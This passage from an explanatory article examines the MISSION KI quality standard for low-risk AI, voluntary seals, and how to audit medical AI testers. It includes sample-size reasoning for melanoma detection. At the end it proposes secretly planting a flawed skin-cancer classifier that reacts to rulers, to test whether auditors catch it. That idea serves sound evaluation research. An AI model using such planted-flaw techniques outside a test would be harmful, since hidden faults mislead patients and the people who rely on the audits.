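MISSION KI's partners presented the finished standard on 26 November 2025. It applies only to systems below the Act's high-risk threshold, which excludes most of the critical uses Dengel talks about. The Act sets few requirements for systems below the threshold, so the standard is mainly a way for their makers to show quality to customers and investors. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the organisations that wrote the standard, and DFKI is not among them. DFKI's work on high-risk systems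 is therefore separate from the standard.

The standard has six dimensions: data quality, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. It divides each dimension into criteria, each criterion into indicators and each indicator into observables, which a tester can check. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI describes the procedure and gives the example of a program that distributes electricity. Discrimination is a minor concern there because the decisions depend on technical measurements, but transparency is very important because operators and regulators need to be able to check why the program sent power one way rather than another.

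One criterion under transparency is explainability. The catalogue doesn't list the observables, so the last steps of this example are invented to show how the method works. An indicator might be that operators can find out why the program made each recommendation. An observable might be that the program displays the three measurements that most affected a recommendation. A tester could check this by changing those measurements in a simulation and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

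The company then grades each observable from A (best) to D (not met) and combines the grades for each criterion. The required result depends on an initial analysis, which rates the need for protection as high, moderate or low. If the need is high for explainability, the system passes only with an A. The result covers one version of the system and lapses if the company changes it significantly or uses it for a different purpose.

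This procedure makes a company write down what it checked and found, unlike a vague promise of "transparent AI". But it has two large limits. Outside validation is optional, so the company may grade itself, and a pass means only that the company's measures appear appropriate for the needs it identified. The standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk, so a customer can't use a pass to estimate how often the system will fail.

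### Does a voluntary seal change anything?

The seal has not appeared in the form that the 2023 plan described. Companies instead get a test report and an open-source tool that guides them through the assessment. The standard outlasted MISSION KI. In February 2026, after the initiative had ended, VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offered companies help with evaluations based on it. The OECD catalogue lists no examples of the standard's use, but this is weak evidence because companies have to submit examples themselves. MISSION KI ran the Kaiserslautern center jointly with DFKI, and DFKI's page on the center has no information about who has paid for it since the initiative ended.

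Even a proper certification seal might attract only companies that would pass anyway. Careless companies would not apply, so products would be no safer than before.

Economists reply that if the best companies show a certificate, customers will start to wonder about the rest. The next-best companies then have a reason to get one too, and so on, until not having one looks like an admission of failure. VDE expects public buyers to use the standard to compare products, which would add to the pressure. The testing company TÜV SÜD has introduced its own mark for low-risk AI, and its machine safety head, Benedikt Pulver, told Quality Digest that many companies already want voluntary assessments. He has an interest in saying so, but TÜV SÜD presumably expected some customers when it launched the mark.

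The economists' reply works only if bad products fail the test. When companies can award themselves an A, a careless company can get the same grade as a careful one, and customers learn little from the grade. Outside validation should therefore be compulsory for any seal that buyers are supposed to rely on. Self-assessment can still help an honest company find faults in its product, but it doesn't require a seal.

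The objection matters less for high-risk systems, because the Act will make the duties compulsory and a voluntary test would be a way to prepare for them. The postponement weakens this reply for now, since the duties will not apply to a maker of diagnostic software until August 2028.

### Testing as a bridge, and three colleagues

The Act's history gives some support to Dengel's hope that shared test criteria will bridge development and regulation. The law leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing these standards were a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. People who know how to test neural networks could have helped write them.

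Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, is more worried about relying on regulation. He represented Germany among the 96 experts who worked on an international AI safety report. In DFKI's 2025 press release on the report, he called for more investment in safety technology and said that Germany and Europe should not try to contain risks through regulation alone. He thinks systems that combine learning from data with formally recorded knowledge could be much more reliable. In DFKI's 2024 magazine, he admitted that current technology meets the Act's requirements only to a limited extent, and that large language models are especially hard to understand. If so, companies would mostly learn from testing that their systems fail, and someone would still have to invent better ones.

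Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, worries more about speed. In a 2026 interview with Elena Müller, *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he said that good regulation gives people time to develop security measures and ways of evaluating AI. The Omnibus did something like the opposite, because it gave companies more time to meet the high-risk duties but did not slow the release of new systems. Sonntag also prefers AI that does narrow tasks, such as recognising malignant tissue in an image, with experts checking and correcting the results. This would make Dengel's bridge easier to build, because a system that does a narrow task is much easier to test than a general assistant.

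The three views fit together fairly well. Krüger wants better technology to test, Sonntag wants time to test it, and Dengel wants researchers and companies to agree on the tests. The views would conflict if a system failed its tests and its maker wanted to sell it anyway, because Krüger warns about regulation and Sonntag calls for more of it. Dengel's statement about working together doesn't resolve that conflict.

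### Who checks the checkers?

Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at TU Darmstadt who also leads research at DFKI, told Börsen-Zeitung in *Who will check the AI checking system?* that a future dataset might contain 100 billion images, far too many for people to look at. AI systems would have to check it, and somebody would then have to check those systems. He wanted authorities to hire people who understand AI, and he warned that the Act should not simply become a new source of income for the big audit firms.

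His practical suggestion was to rely on good random samples. This avoids having to inspect everything, but it takes more data than one might expect. If a program misses a share $p$ of melanomas, the chance that it catches all $n$ in a random sample is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a tester has 20 melanomas from dark-skinned patients and the program catches all of them. A program that misses 14% of such melanomas would catch all 20 about one time in twenty, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 melanomas with no misses. Melanoma is rare on dark skin, so collecting 300 could take years, and a company that tests its own program will be tempted to stop at 20.

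DFKI has a conflict of interest because more testing would bring it work and because it also helps to write the tests. In TrustifAI, it is trying out its methods on medical applications that it is itself developing with partners. Adriano Lucieri, the lead author of the group's skin cancer studies, co-wrote the magazine's account of the project. Even honest researchers who know a system's weaknesses may, without noticing, write tests for the faults they have already fixed.

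There are still good reasons for the arrangement. People who have never built a medical classifier are unlikely to know how one fails, and early test methods require systems whose inner workings testers can examine. Kersting's comparison with financial auditors suggests a way to keep the developers' knowledge while reducing the conflict of interest. An outside body could get full access to a company's system, keep its trade secrets confidential and publish only the verdict. DFKI could help design the tests but leave the verdict on its own systems to someone else.

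The test methods also need to be checked. An outside group could secretly train a skin cancer classifier to react to rulers in the photographs, mix it in with sound classifiers and ask DFKI's testers to find it. Finding it would be much better evidence for the method than a pass for one of DFKI's own products.
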